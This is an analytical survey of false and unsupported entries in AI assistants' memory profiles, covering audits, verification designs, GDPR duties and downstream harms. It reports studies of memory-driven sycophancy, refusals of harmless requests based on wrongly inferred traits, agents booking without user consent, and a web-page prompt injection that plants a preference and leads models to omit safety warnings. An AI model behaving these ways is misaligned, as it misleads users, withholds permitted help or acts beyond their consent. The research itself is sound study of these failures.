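These are big improvements, but they don't show that the profiles contain fewer unsupported claims. For the first goal, OpenAI uses prompts that require a fact about the user and rewards ChatGPT for using that fact correctly. In one example, a user asks what to buy for their underwater photography setup, and ChatGPT has to remember which camera they own. If the profile also contained an invented claim about the user's job, the answer would be just as good.

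A system can improve its recall by storing more of everything, including false claims. Suppose a user has revealed 100 facts. An old system stores 68 of them along with 5 invented claims, and a new one stores 83 along with 30. Recall rises by 15 points, but the share of unsupported claims in the profile also rises, from 7% to 27%. The counts of invented claims are hypothetical, but MemOS showed a similar pattern in HaluMem, capturing more of the real facts from longer histories while the accuracy of its entries fell.

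The test of preferences has the same gap. OpenAI describes checking whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. To catch overgeneralisation, the test would also need to include users like Dana, who once asked for a vegetarian dinner idea for a guest and should still get suggestions that include meat.

According to OpenAI, the third score measures whether ChatGPT answers correctly when the passage of time matters, as in the example of take-out after the Singapore trip. Windows Report calls this "long-term accuracy", which could be mistaken for the accuracy of the stored claims. The score should catch some stale claims, but only those that affect an answer in the test.

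All three scores also depend on the model that writes the answers, and a better model could score higher with the same profile. We can't tell from the published scores whether the 2026 system invents less than the old one. It may well, since it can compare many conversations before writing anything.

### Synthesised profiles

As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have measured how many claims in a synthesised profile from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are unsupported. The one-in-ten estimate comes from the separate notes of ChatGPT's older system. A summary that combines dozens of chats could have fewer errors, because it draws on more evidence, or more, because combining remarks gives the model more opportunities to infer.

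Auditing the new profiles is also harder. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's current export no longer contains memory entries, and they found no comparable field for Claude or Gemini. Donors would have to copy their memory summary by hand on the day they request their chats. A synthesised sentence also has no single message that triggered it, so researchers couldn't start from that message and widen the context, as Dash and colleagues did. A user on OpenAI's forum describes a similar problem in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, complaining that the summary makes it harder to tell what ChatGPT knows from what it is inferring.

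Newer studies described as audits measure other things. MemAudit used simulated users and add-on memory software, and Ma and colleagues caution against generalizing its results to all real users. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five real assistants in June and July 2026, but with invented users.

They created two people with 83 personal details each, such as jobs, illnesses and family events, and gave them unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. Software then chatted with each assistant as these people, mentioning the details during ordinary tasks without asking the assistant to remember them. The researchers deleted the chats but kept the stored memory. They looked at the page where users can read their memories, if there was one, and asked about each detail directly ("Do you remember my…?"). The results are in percent of the 83 details:

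| Assistant | On the memory page | In answers to direct questions | Found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| Copilot | 0 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |

The last column also includes answers to general questions such as "What do you remember about me?" ChatGPT's page contained less than half of the details found by all methods combined. For Claude, the page and the direct questions each revealed 21 of the 26 details found by all methods, so five were missing from the page. Anyone who checks only the visible profile could therefore miss much of what the assistant has stored, and any mistakes in it.

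The sizes of these gaps may change. Jarin and colleagues used free accounts while OpenAI was still extending its new system to free users. Claude and Gemini have both changed their memory pages since.

The study counted only the planted details, so a memory page with 33 of them and 50 made-up entries would get the same score as a page with the 33 alone. The same design would suit the missing audit of unsupported entries very well, because the researchers wrote everything the fictional users said. There are no deleted chats or forgotten emails to allow for, so an entry with no source in the conversations is unsupported. Jarin and colleagues also saved copies of the memory pages, so someone could count the unsupported entries without running the experiment again.

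## Checking entries as they are written and tracing them afterwards

A memory system can also check an entry before storing it. This is the best time to check whether the conversation supports the entry, because the user hasn't yet deleted the conversation and the software can identify exactly which messages the model has just read. Someone checking an export six months later has neither advantage. If a bad entry is stored anyway, a record of its source makes the entry easier to find, and the user may be able to correct it.

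### ProMem's cascade

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, describe a system called ProMem, in which a small entailment model does most of the checking and a language model handles only what the small one rejects. GPT-4o mini first drafts entries from a session, and a completeness check adds events that the draft missed. Each entry then goes through a cascade:

1. The software matches the entry to the most relevant turn of the conversation.
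2. The entailment model tests whether that turn supports the entry. If it does, the entry stays.
3. If it doesn't, a language model splits the entry into single facts.
4. The entailment model tests each fact against the same turn and keeps those that pass.
5. A language model sees each remaining fact next to the turn, and either revises it to match or discards it.
6. The software puts the surviving facts back together.

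Suppose the entry is "Dana has a shift on a children's ward on Friday", but Dana never mentioned children. The whole entry fails at step 2. Once the entry is split into separate claims, the shift and the day pass, and only "children's" has to be removed.

Yang and colleagues tested ProMem on HaluMem, the set of invented users, and then removed one part at a time. The results are in percent:

| Version | Reference facts captured | Accuracy | Correct answers | Answers with false content | Answers with missing content |
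|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4 | 94.7 | 63.4 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| No support check | 80.8 | 93.4 | 60.4 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| No completeness check | 69.5 | 94.5 | 58.5 | 18.0 | 23.6 |
| Single extraction | 54.0 | 92.6 | 50.6 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

The support check cut the entries' error rate from 6.6% to 5.3%, or by about a fifth. Its effect on answers was larger, and it isn't clear why.

"Accuracy" here probably means HaluMem's target precision, the more lenient measure, which ignores entries on subjects outside the answer key. The figures for Mem0 and the other baselines in the same comparison are target precision. In a separate analysis, ProMem's support check flagged 108 of 1,284 entries (8.4%), more than the 6.6% scored as wrong without the check. Either some of the flags were false alarms, or the check also catches errors that the score leaves out.

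Step 4 is a weakness in the cascade because it tests all the facts in an entry against a single turn. If an entry combines Dana's ward shift with her marathon plan from another message, one half will fail even though she said both. The language model then receives that half alongside the wrong turn, with instructions to discard anything the turn doesn't mention and no way to check other turns.

The paper also doesn't restrict the matching to the user's turns. If the assistant had written "as a nurse, you must be used to long shifts", that turn would entail "Dana is a nurse". A safer version would accept only the user's turns as evidence and show the assistant's turns as context.

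ProMem takes about 21 seconds and four language model calls per session. Yang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the work happens in the background and the system may read an entry many times after writing it once.

### Why repeated agreement doesn't prove support

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, use a simpler check. Before storing an entry $m$, the software asks a language model $K$ times how strongly the source text $c$ supports it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the scores:

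$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The recommended settings are five scores and a minimum average of 0.7. To test the method, Zhang and Li took facts from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MSC, and made a false version of each by changing one detail. For example, "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became "Germany". They also built a synthetic test from short, unambiguous texts. They report how much of the stored material was false. Their precision and recall figures also show how many of the true and false facts got through:

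| Test | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of what was stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |
| LoCoMo | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |
| MSC | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |

Half of the candidate facts were false by design, so 36.7% on MSC is an improvement, but the gate still stored more than half of the false facts. On LoCoMo it kept out more of the false facts but also rejected 42% of the true ones. Zhang and Li explain that LoCoMo's facts are often implicit or spread over many turns, while the judge's instructions require explicit support. The results also depend on the choice of judge. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gate stored 68% of LoCoMo's true facts and 16% of the false ones.

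In the two conversation tests, the gate searched for evidence in the stored memory, where the researchers had already placed the true facts. This makes the 42% more surprising. A gate that relies on stored memory could also accept a new entry because it agrees with an old mistake.

On the synthetic test with Qwen2.5 32B, averaging ten scores instead of using one reduced the false share only from 6.9% to 5.6%, while raising the minimum average from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced it from 6.9% to 1.2%. Averaging removes random variation between a judge's scores, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

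The same problem affects systems that extract memories several times and keep what the runs agree on. Suppose a system runs the extraction five times and stores whatever appears in at least three runs. With invented probabilities for a single run:

| What the model writes | Chance in one run | Chance of being stored |
|---|---|---|
| A random slip, such as a misread date | 10% | 1% |
| "Dana is a nurse", from "my ward shift" | 80% | 94% |
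| "Dana only runs in the evening", which she said | 30% | 16% |

The vote removes random errors, but it keeps the unsupported guess because most runs make it, and usually drops the supported detail because most runs omit it. Agreement therefore shows what the model tends to write, which depends on its training as well as on the conversation. "Vegetarian" appeared in three of the five attempts to rebuild Dana's profile, so it would have passed this vote.

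Scoring the entry against the source text is better than counting extractions, since the judge at least has access to the evidence. But Zhang and Li call consistency "a proxy for correctness", and a model that wrongly infers from a ward shift that someone is a nurse can make the same mistake five times.

### Separating facts from events

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, try to prevent overgeneralisation by storing different kinds of memory separately. Their system has one store for stable facts, one for events and one for rules about how to respond. In their example, a user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system should record this as an event and not turn it into a general fact that ibuprofen works for headaches, especially if the user has asthma.

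In MemGuard, a new entry can update only entries in its own store, so Dana's request for a vegetarian dinner, stored as an event, couldn't overwrite a fact about her usual diet. But a language model decides which store an entry belongs in. If it writes "Dana is a vegetarian" and stores that as a stable fact, no step compares the sentence with the dinner request. The self-verification step searches the conversation for information that the entries missed, but doesn't check whether the conversation supports the entries.

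MemGuard nevertheless scored 89.5% on HaluMem's accuracy measure, this time counting every entry, compared with 61.9% for the best of the older systems. Part of that gap comes from the models, since MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the older results used GPT-4o for both. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, its accuracy was 74.5%, although they call the original comparison conservative because GPT-4o is the stronger model. The gain from MemGuard's design is therefore probably nearer 13 points than 28.

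Strict separation can also lower accuracy. On a set of questions about personal histories, separate stores alone reduced it from 76.3% to 69.7% because related evidence ended up in different places. Accuracy rose to 79.4% only after Ha and colleagues added links between related entries and a step that chooses which stores to search. The system also takes about 18 seconds to write ten entries, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS. Ha and colleagues don't report how many supported entries it wrongly skips.

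### Checking merged entries

Merging gives a system another chance to introduce errors, even if the original entries were sound. In *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a merged entry replaces its originals only if it meets three conditions:

- At least two of three judge prompts find that it has lost nothing. One prompt tests strict entailment, one goes through a checklist of facts, and one tells the judge to hunt for a lost detail.
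- It keeps at least 45% of the originals' words, not counting common ones such as "the".
- It is at least 10% shorter than the originals combined.

A different model then audited 100 accepted merges and found no lost facts, compared with 18 in 100 merges made without the conditions. With only 100 merges audited, the true loss rate could still be almost 3%. The auditor, Mistral 7B, is also a small model and may have missed some losses.

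The condition on words can reject a faithful paraphrase. The system rejected one proposed merge of greetings and small talk that satisfied two of the three judges, because it kept only 28% of the words and dropped "kids", "work" and "research". This strictness is partly deliberate, since a keyword search can't find an entry that has lost its distinctive words. Anand and colleagues don't report how many good merges the condition rejected. The accepted merges shrank the active store by only 1.4%.

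The larger problem for faithfulness is that the judges check the merged entry only for missing information, not for added claims that the originals don't support. Suppose a system merges "Dana runs twice a week" and "Dana asked for a marathon plan" into "Dana runs twice a week to train for a marathon". The merged entry keeps everything important but adds a reason for running that Dana may never have given.

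Anand and colleagues already use a judge to look for fabrications in the new summary sentences that MEMOIR can optionally write. It rejected a summary that had turned a stray mention of a painting into a separate factual claim. The same judge could easily check every merge too. MEMOIR also archives the originals, so someone who finds a bad merge later can undo it.

### Keeping the original messages

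Archiving originals is a simple form of provenance. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, build a memory system, TierMem, around it. TierMem stores the complete conversation in unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens, each with a permanent identifier. When a page is full, a language model writes short summaries of it, and the software attaches the page's identifier to each summary.

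To answer a question, TierMem first searches the summaries. A small model called a router then decides whether they contain enough evidence. If not, the system reads the linked pages and, when necessary, searches the rest of the log. If a summary has reduced "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", the log still contains the original words, which the system can check when someone asks whether a snack is safe.

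These are the results on LoCoMo:

| What the system reads | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, and pages when needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the system uses 54% fewer input tokens than reading the pages every time, but this figure leaves out the tokens the router reads. The table includes them, which lowers the reduction to 46%. The router also caught only 72% of the cases in which the summaries were insufficient and the pages had the answer. In the rest, the system relied on an inadequate summary even though the source was available.

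The links themselves made a modest difference to accuracy. When the system had to search the pages without them, overall accuracy was 83.6%, and accuracy on the questions sent to the pages fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. Someone checking a profile would benefit more from the links, because a link saves them most of the search for evidence.

The software attaches a page's identifier to every summary written from that page, including any that the model invented. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate what these links do when they write that the links prevent hallucinations. A link shows which page the model was given when it wrote the entry, but a judge still has to decide whether that page supports the entry.

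TierMem has a stricter method for facts that it extracts while answering a question. The model has to copy out a supporting quotation, and an ordinary program searches the pages for those exact words. The model never supplies the page number, so it can't invent one. A match proves that the quotation exists, but not that it supports the fact. For example, Dana could say "my ward shift" without being a nurse. If the program can't find the exact words, it links the fact to a page with similar keywords, which is much weaker evidence. An auditable system should mark such links as uncertain.

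### Labels, storage and deletion

A link is more useful with a label for how the information arrived. If Dana's assistant had kept such a record, part of her profile might look like this:

| Entry | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a marathon plan | Dana, 12 January | Stated |
| Possibly a nurse | Dana, 22 April: "my ward shift" | Inferred |
| Father has diabetes | Dana, 14 May (chat deleted) | Stated |

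The software can label an entry "imported" or "edited by the user" without a language model's judgment, because it can track whether the text came from the user, the assistant, a file or a box for importing memories. Only the choice between "stated" and "inferred" requires interpreting the text. The record for an imported entry should also show which assistant it came from.

Each claim in a memory entry needs its own link to the evidence for it. When TierMem updates an entry, the new version keeps the old version's links and adds links to the new evidence. The sources remain traceable, but after several updates an entry might have six links and no indication of which one supports the claim that the user is a nurse.

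The extra storage probably matters little for ChatGPT or Claude, which already keep a user's chats until someone deletes them or they expire. It matters more for add-on memory software that saves space by discarding the conversation. Zhu and colleagues measure tokens and time but not storage.

Messages can't be deleted from a log that never changes, and the paper doesn't describe how to handle deletion requests. A real system would have to remove the message, any quotations copied from it, and any summaries based only on it. Links identify the affected entries. If an entry also has other sources, the system can check it again against those.

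If the user deletes a chat but keeps the entry, the system could retain a stub such as "stated by the user, 14 May, chat deleted". In the case of Dana's father, that line would have made most of the investigation unnecessary. But even a stub shows that a conversation took place that day, so users should be able to remove it too.

### What users can see and correct

In 2024, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT now shows a Sources list below some answers, which partly fills this gap. According to OpenAI's help page, users may be able to open a source, mark it as irrelevant, correct or delete a saved memory, or delete a chat.

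The list shows what influenced an answer but doesn't trace a memory entry back to the conversations behind it, as provenance would. A false sentence in the memory summary may not appear in any list if it hasn't influenced an answer. The list can also be incomplete, and OpenAI leaves it out of conversations shared through a link.

Correcting a claim in ChatGPT can take several steps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved detail completely, the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, and every chat, file and connected app that contains it. Deleting those chats also destroys the evidence that the entry was wrong, so anyone who wants to audit the profile should export it first.

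Claude's memory is simpler to correct, because an edit to a topic applies to every later conversation. When Claude refers to previous conversations, it shows citations that link to the original chats. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention these links in the list of topics, so a user who finds "works as a nurse" there may still have to search past chats for the source.

Claude also lets users review some entries as they are saved. If a user allows it to remember sensitive topics such as health, Claude shows a notice above the message box whenever it saves one, so the user can check the entry while they still remember the conversation. On older mobile apps that can't show the notice, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics. A notice for every entry would be tiresome, but a memory system could show them only for inferences about the user.

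All of this relies on users noticing mistakes. No published study appears to have planted errors in people's own memory profiles and counted how many they found. The nearest evidence comes from *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), in which Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then handed them all the same description. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Its statements, such as one about having a lot of unused capacity, were vague enough to fit almost anyone.

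People would probably be much better at checking an entry like "has a diabetic father" than one like "values honest feedback". But about half of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined described a state of mind, and few users will object to a note that they want to make meaningful changes in their life, whatever the note is based on.

Forer's students believed that the description came from their test results, and users may similarly trust a profile because they believe it came from their conversations. Showing the original message next to each entry could help users check whether they said something, rather than judge whether it sounds like them. A study could test this by adding false entries to volunteers' profiles, some specific and some vague or flattering, and showing the sources to only half of the volunteers.

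### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for, without delay, and must be able to demonstrate that they comply. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. A company normally has one month to respond to such a request, or up to three if it is complex. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of a claim can ask the company to restrict its use while the company checks it.

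These duties extend to inferences. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this can include opinions and assessments. In its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the right of correction to both the data used to build a profile and the profile itself.

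The guidelines give the example of a computer system that puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If the patient never becomes ill, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it recorded only a likelihood. The patient can still add a statement. By the same reasoning, if Dana is a porter, "possibly a nurse; mentioned a ward shift" could still be accurate, but "is a nurse" would not be.

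The legal duty concerns truth more than faithfulness. The user who pretended to be a doctor can have that entry corrected, even though it is faithful to the conversation. The claim that Dana cares for her father counts as accurate even if the assistant guessed it, although the GDPR's separate rules on health data may restrict storing his diagnosis. "Don't mention this again" is probably not enough to correct a false claim, because the claim may stay in the profile.

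If Dana does live in Leeds, she would rely on the UK's version of the GDPR, which has equivalent rules. She could also ask for a copy of her data and, for anything the company didn't collect from her, any available information about its source. If the company never recorded where an entry came from, it may have no source information to give her.

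## What errors in user profiles mean for alignment

The assistant acts on an entry in Dana's profile whether or not the company can tell her where it came from. Research on *alignment* studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and much of it concerns systems with the wrong goals. A false memory profile causes trouble even when the goal is right. If Dana asks for a week of dinners and her profile wrongly lists her as a vegetarian, an assistant whose only goal is to please her will leave out meat, and one that pursued that goal more diligently would leave it out more thoroughly. She may never find out why, because a week of vegetarian dinners looks like a normal answer.

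### Preferences, honesty and safety

The most obvious harm is that an assistant acts on a preference the user doesn't have. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user ignores this and asks when their passport expires, but the memory software stores the suggestion as the user's own preference. This wrong-speaker error matters more when the assistant can act on its own. In another case, an assistant suggested booking campsites automatically whenever places became available. The user never agreed, but when memory contained only the suggestion, all three agents tested went ahead with the booking.

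The assistant can also do harm by presenting a guess as knowledge. If it writes "as a nurse, you'll know the dosing rules", it implies that Dana told it her job, which is misleading if she didn't, even if she is a nurse. Unlike the harm of serving the wrong preference, this harm depends on whether the profile entry is faithful to the conversations, not on whether it is true.

The most serious harm occurs when an assistant adjusts its warnings or refusals to an age, illness or level of expertise that it has wrongly inferred. *ColaBench* (2026) describes a failure in which a user confirmed taking a prescription pain medicine and the memory system classed it as an opioid. The assistant then applied guidance for opioid users. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a guardrail that deliberately adapts its refusals to a user's profile. In its example, a user asks for a large sugary cake, and the system treats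 the order as harmful because the profile lists type 2 diabetes with a confidence of 0.9. If Dana's profile wrongly listed her father's diabetes as her own, such a guardrail could refuse her order for a birthday cake.

Models also adjust refusals without being designed to. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that mentioning a mental health condition in a user's bio tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, but several models also refused harmless tasks more often. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 models. The personas affected refusals less in more capable models, so the effect of these traits may be fading. Neither study tested a wrongly inferred age, which might keep ordinary information from an adult recorded as a teenager or remove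 a protection from a teenager recorded as an adult.

Concern about unequal treatment predates these memory features. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) cites studies in which models gave less complete answers to people presented as laypeople, less educated or non-native speakers. Those studies put the trait in the prompt, as Kantharuban and colleagues did with race. When an assistant has memory, one mention of a trait can affect every later conversation, and the trait can be the model's own guess.

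### Memories that make models agree

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory makes sycophancy worse, using 598 questions on science, medicine and ethics. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer, and two models simulated a short conversation in which a user expressed that misconception.

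The tested model then answered the question alone, after the full conversation, or with the entries that a memory system had extracted from it. The measure is

$$\text{sycophancy} = P\bigl(y = y^{*} \mid y^{0} = \hat{y}\bigr)$$

Among the questions that the model got right when asked alone ($y^0 = \hat{y}$), this is the share where its new answer $y$ is the user's wrong answer $y^*$. These are the results for GPT-5.2, in percent:

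| Questions | Full conversation | Zep | MemOS | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Ethics | 5.7 | 18.1 | 34.3 | 41.2 |

All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory. The effect was small for science and very large for ethics, although the ethical questions came from scenarios on which people broadly agree.

A memory system can keep the user's misconception and drop the assistant's objection to it. On the ethical questions, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep retained more of the criticism, and its rate fell from 24.8% when the assistant supported the view to 15.7% when it criticised it. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate was 6.9%, so the system could record a change of mind if the user expressed it.

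Lost context explains only part of the sycophancy, because models apparently also give a statement more weight when it is presented as a memory. When the complete conversation was presented as "memories", the models averaged 21.4% sycophancy on the ethical questions, compared with 12.6% when the same text came with a minimal prompt.

One of the remedies reduced sycophancy but made the profile less faithful. Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract them too, and sycophancy on the ethical questions fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. But the new entries typically attributed both the misconception and its correction to the user. Replacing the extracted entries with a summary that kept track of who had said what worked better, lowering sycophancy to 12.8%.

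Most of the original entries would probably pass a faithfulness check, since the user had expressed the belief. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a model treats a user's belief as evidence about the world, not when the profile misrepresents the user. Entries with correct beliefs also influenced answers. When a model had been wrong without memory, such an entry corrected its answer in 38% to 43% of cases for science, and more often for ethics.

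Memory profiles made from real conversations can also make models' advice more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Models then gave advice on personal conflicts, with or without a memory profile made from those chats, and a judge recorded whether each reply said the user had done anything wrong. Profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

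*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% on tests of sycophancy and 53% on tests of whether memories from one part of a user's life intrude on another. However, the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these are not the rates to expect in everyday use. The largest group of sycophancy cases concerned the user's profession. If a profile says Dana is a nurse and her conversations don't support that, an assistant could therefore defer to her on a medical question when it should correct her.

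### Factual answers and emotional reasoning

Memory can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the user saying they learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2% with such remarks in memory.

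Another of their tests is closer to the case of a false entry, because it involves preferences that have changed. The small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0's search returned only the new preference, and 26% of the time when it also returned the old one. The two groups contained different questions, so the old preference may not account for the whole difference.

In Sun, Zhan and colleagues' *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), the errors affected what simulated learners came to believe. Small language models played students who questioned a larger model, their teacher, about 100 facts they didn't know. Some teachers received a user's chat history, and their students scored 10.5% lower on average than the other students. In a separate test, factual accuracy fell as the models received more of the user's history. The histories weren't deliberately false. A 1-billion-parameter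 model is also a poor stand-in for a person, who might notice a strange answer and look it up.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive personalisation more broadly. Its 1,700 questions test whether an assistant brings up irrelevant personal details, repeats itself across different questions, or agrees too readily. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some of this drop is almost inevitable, since an assistant with no memory can hardly bring up irrelevant personal details.

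The 200 OP-Bench questions about false memories are more informative, though the falsehood is in the question, not the profile. They ask about plausible events that the user's history doesn't contain. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting these suggestions fell from 68 out of 100 without memory to 22 with Mem0. Having some real memories seems to have made the model more likely to confirm invented ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without memory and fell to 17 with it.

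Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied emotional reasoning in *The Personalization Trap*. They gave 15 models a standard test with questions such as choosing what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion (joy). The user isn't part of the story, so a profile shouldn't affect the answer. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 user profiles. The versions differed in things like wealth, family background and connections.

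Scores changed significantly for 11 of the models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones, so most of its drop came from having any profile at all. With ambiguous items removed, the test had only 33 questions, so one question is worth three points in the score without a profile. The gap between the two kinds of profile is still a concern, because a model that wrongly inferred from a few remarks that a user was poor might understand that user's questions about feelings slightly less well.

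### The same question with a true, a false and no entry

Most of these experiments compare memory with no memory, which doesn't isolate the effect of an error:

| Study | What the memory contained | Whether it tested false entries about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bensal and colleagues | Mistaken beliefs that the user had expressed | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Profiles from real chats | Not separately |
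| Pulipaka and colleagues | Invented memories, treated as correct | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Past beliefs and preferences | Only outdated ones |
| Sun, Zhan and colleagues | Chat histories | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Memories of long conversations | No, only false memories in questions |
| Fang and colleagues | Invented profiles irrelevant to the question | No |
| Cahyono | Stated, inferred and planted preferences | Yes, the planted ones |

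Cahyono comes closest to the needed experiment. The study has 100 everyday questions, each with a few fixed facts about the user and two or three points that a safe answer must include. Only the rest of the memory changes between conditions. In one condition, the user has said that they prefer short, simple answers. In another, the user asks for a summary of a web page with a visible line that tells AI assistants to remember this same preference. The user never expressed it, so the resulting entry is unfaithful.

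Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite saved the planted preference every time. It then left out an essential point in 65% of answers, compared with 64% when the user had stated the preference and 16% when the preference was neither planted nor stated. DeepSeek V4 Pro also always saved it, and the corresponding figures were 24%, 23% and 7%. Once an entry is in memory, the model cannot detect that it is false. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted line, and its answers didn't change.

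A stronger line, which added that the user didn't want warnings, raised the omissions to 93% for Gemini and 84% for DeepSeek. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. Gemini's answer shrank from 333 words, starting with a warning never to run it indoors, to "Under an eave or awning." In nearly all such omissions, the answer gave no sign that anything had been left out. With the same line in memory, DeepSeek also made 95% of choices that depend on the user's values, such as between two kinds of life insurance, without explaining the trade-off.

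The effect of over-inference was less clear. When a user remarked in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers, the models usually stored this as a general trait. Omissions rose for four of the five models, but the increase was clear only for DeepSeek when compared with the same chat without the remark. Recording that the user worked in the relevant profession made GPT-6 Luna omit essential points more often (10% of answers, up from 4%). Wrongly inferring expertise could therefore cause the same omissions, though the effect wasn't clear in the other four models.

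Cahyono scored whether answers were complete, not whether they suited the person. Some of the shortening is a benefit for someone who wants short answers. The missing experiment would use real or simulated people whose attributes are known. An assistant would answer each person's question with a true entry, with a false entry of the same length and style, and with no entry. Judges who know the person would then score how well each answer serves that person.

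Let $Q_T$, $Q_F$ and $Q_0$ be the average scores with a true, a false and no entry. A true entry adds $Q_T - Q_0$ and a false one costs $Q_0 - Q_F$. If a share $f$ of the entries used is false, memory improves the average answer only when

$$f < \frac{Q_T - Q_0}{Q_T - Q_F}$$

Suppose, using invented scores, that a true entry about diet raises an assistant's score on recipe questions from 70 to 80, and a false one lowers it to 60. Memory then helps on average if fewer than half of the entries are false. If a true entry raises the score on medicine questions from 70 to 75 but a false one lowers it to 20, memory helps only if fewer than about 9% are false. A rough estimate from the donated data is that about one in ten of ChatGPT's old saved memories was unsupported. This suggests that an error rate that is fine for recipes may be too high for medicines, although it doesn't measure the share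 of entries that are false, since some unsupported claims are true and some faithful ones are false.

The condition with no entry is essential. In Fang and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 11 points lower with an advantaged profile than with no profile, and less than 3 points lower still with a disadvantaged one. If an experiment compared only a false profile with no profile, the whole loss would seem to come from the falsehood, even though any profile would have caused most of it.

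The false entries should also resemble errors that memory systems make, such as recording a guest's diet as the user's or last year's job as the current one. An absurd entry would be too easy for the model to ignore. Repeating the test with "possibly" in front of each entry could show whether marking entries as guesses reduces the damage.

### How an error can feed itself

A false profile entry can help create evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose Dana's profile wrongly says she is vegetarian, so the assistant suggests only vegetarian dinners. She likes the lentil curry, asks how long it keeps, and a month later wants something similar. When the software next updates her profile, it finds several chats about vegetarian food and keeps the entry. An auditor who later checks the profile finds the same chats and may mark the entry as supported, unless they count only evidence that predates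 the entry.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured part of this loop. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 attributes from a real US census record, such as age, occupation and health insurance. Every user had 80 conversations with an assistant that either could or couldn't see its summaries of the earlier ones. When it could see them, 38% of its responses used a personal detail that came only from an earlier conversation. Many of these responses took the detail for granted, and users usually didn't object.

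Wrong details appeared in only about 3% of these responses, but they often persisted. The simulated users corrected 31% of them. The software recorded 45% again as uncorrected, and 33% appeared in the model's next set of guesses about the user. When the simulated users had instructions not to reveal personal details, they corrected only 3%, because correcting a wrong detail usually means giving the right one. In that case, the software recorded 68% again.

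Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether the loop strengthens itself. In ten conversations, they removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's responses. Users' later disclosures of those attributes fell by about twice as much as would be expected from the effect on the next message alone, so each mention also made later mentions more likely. However, this result covers all personal details, most of which were correct.

 

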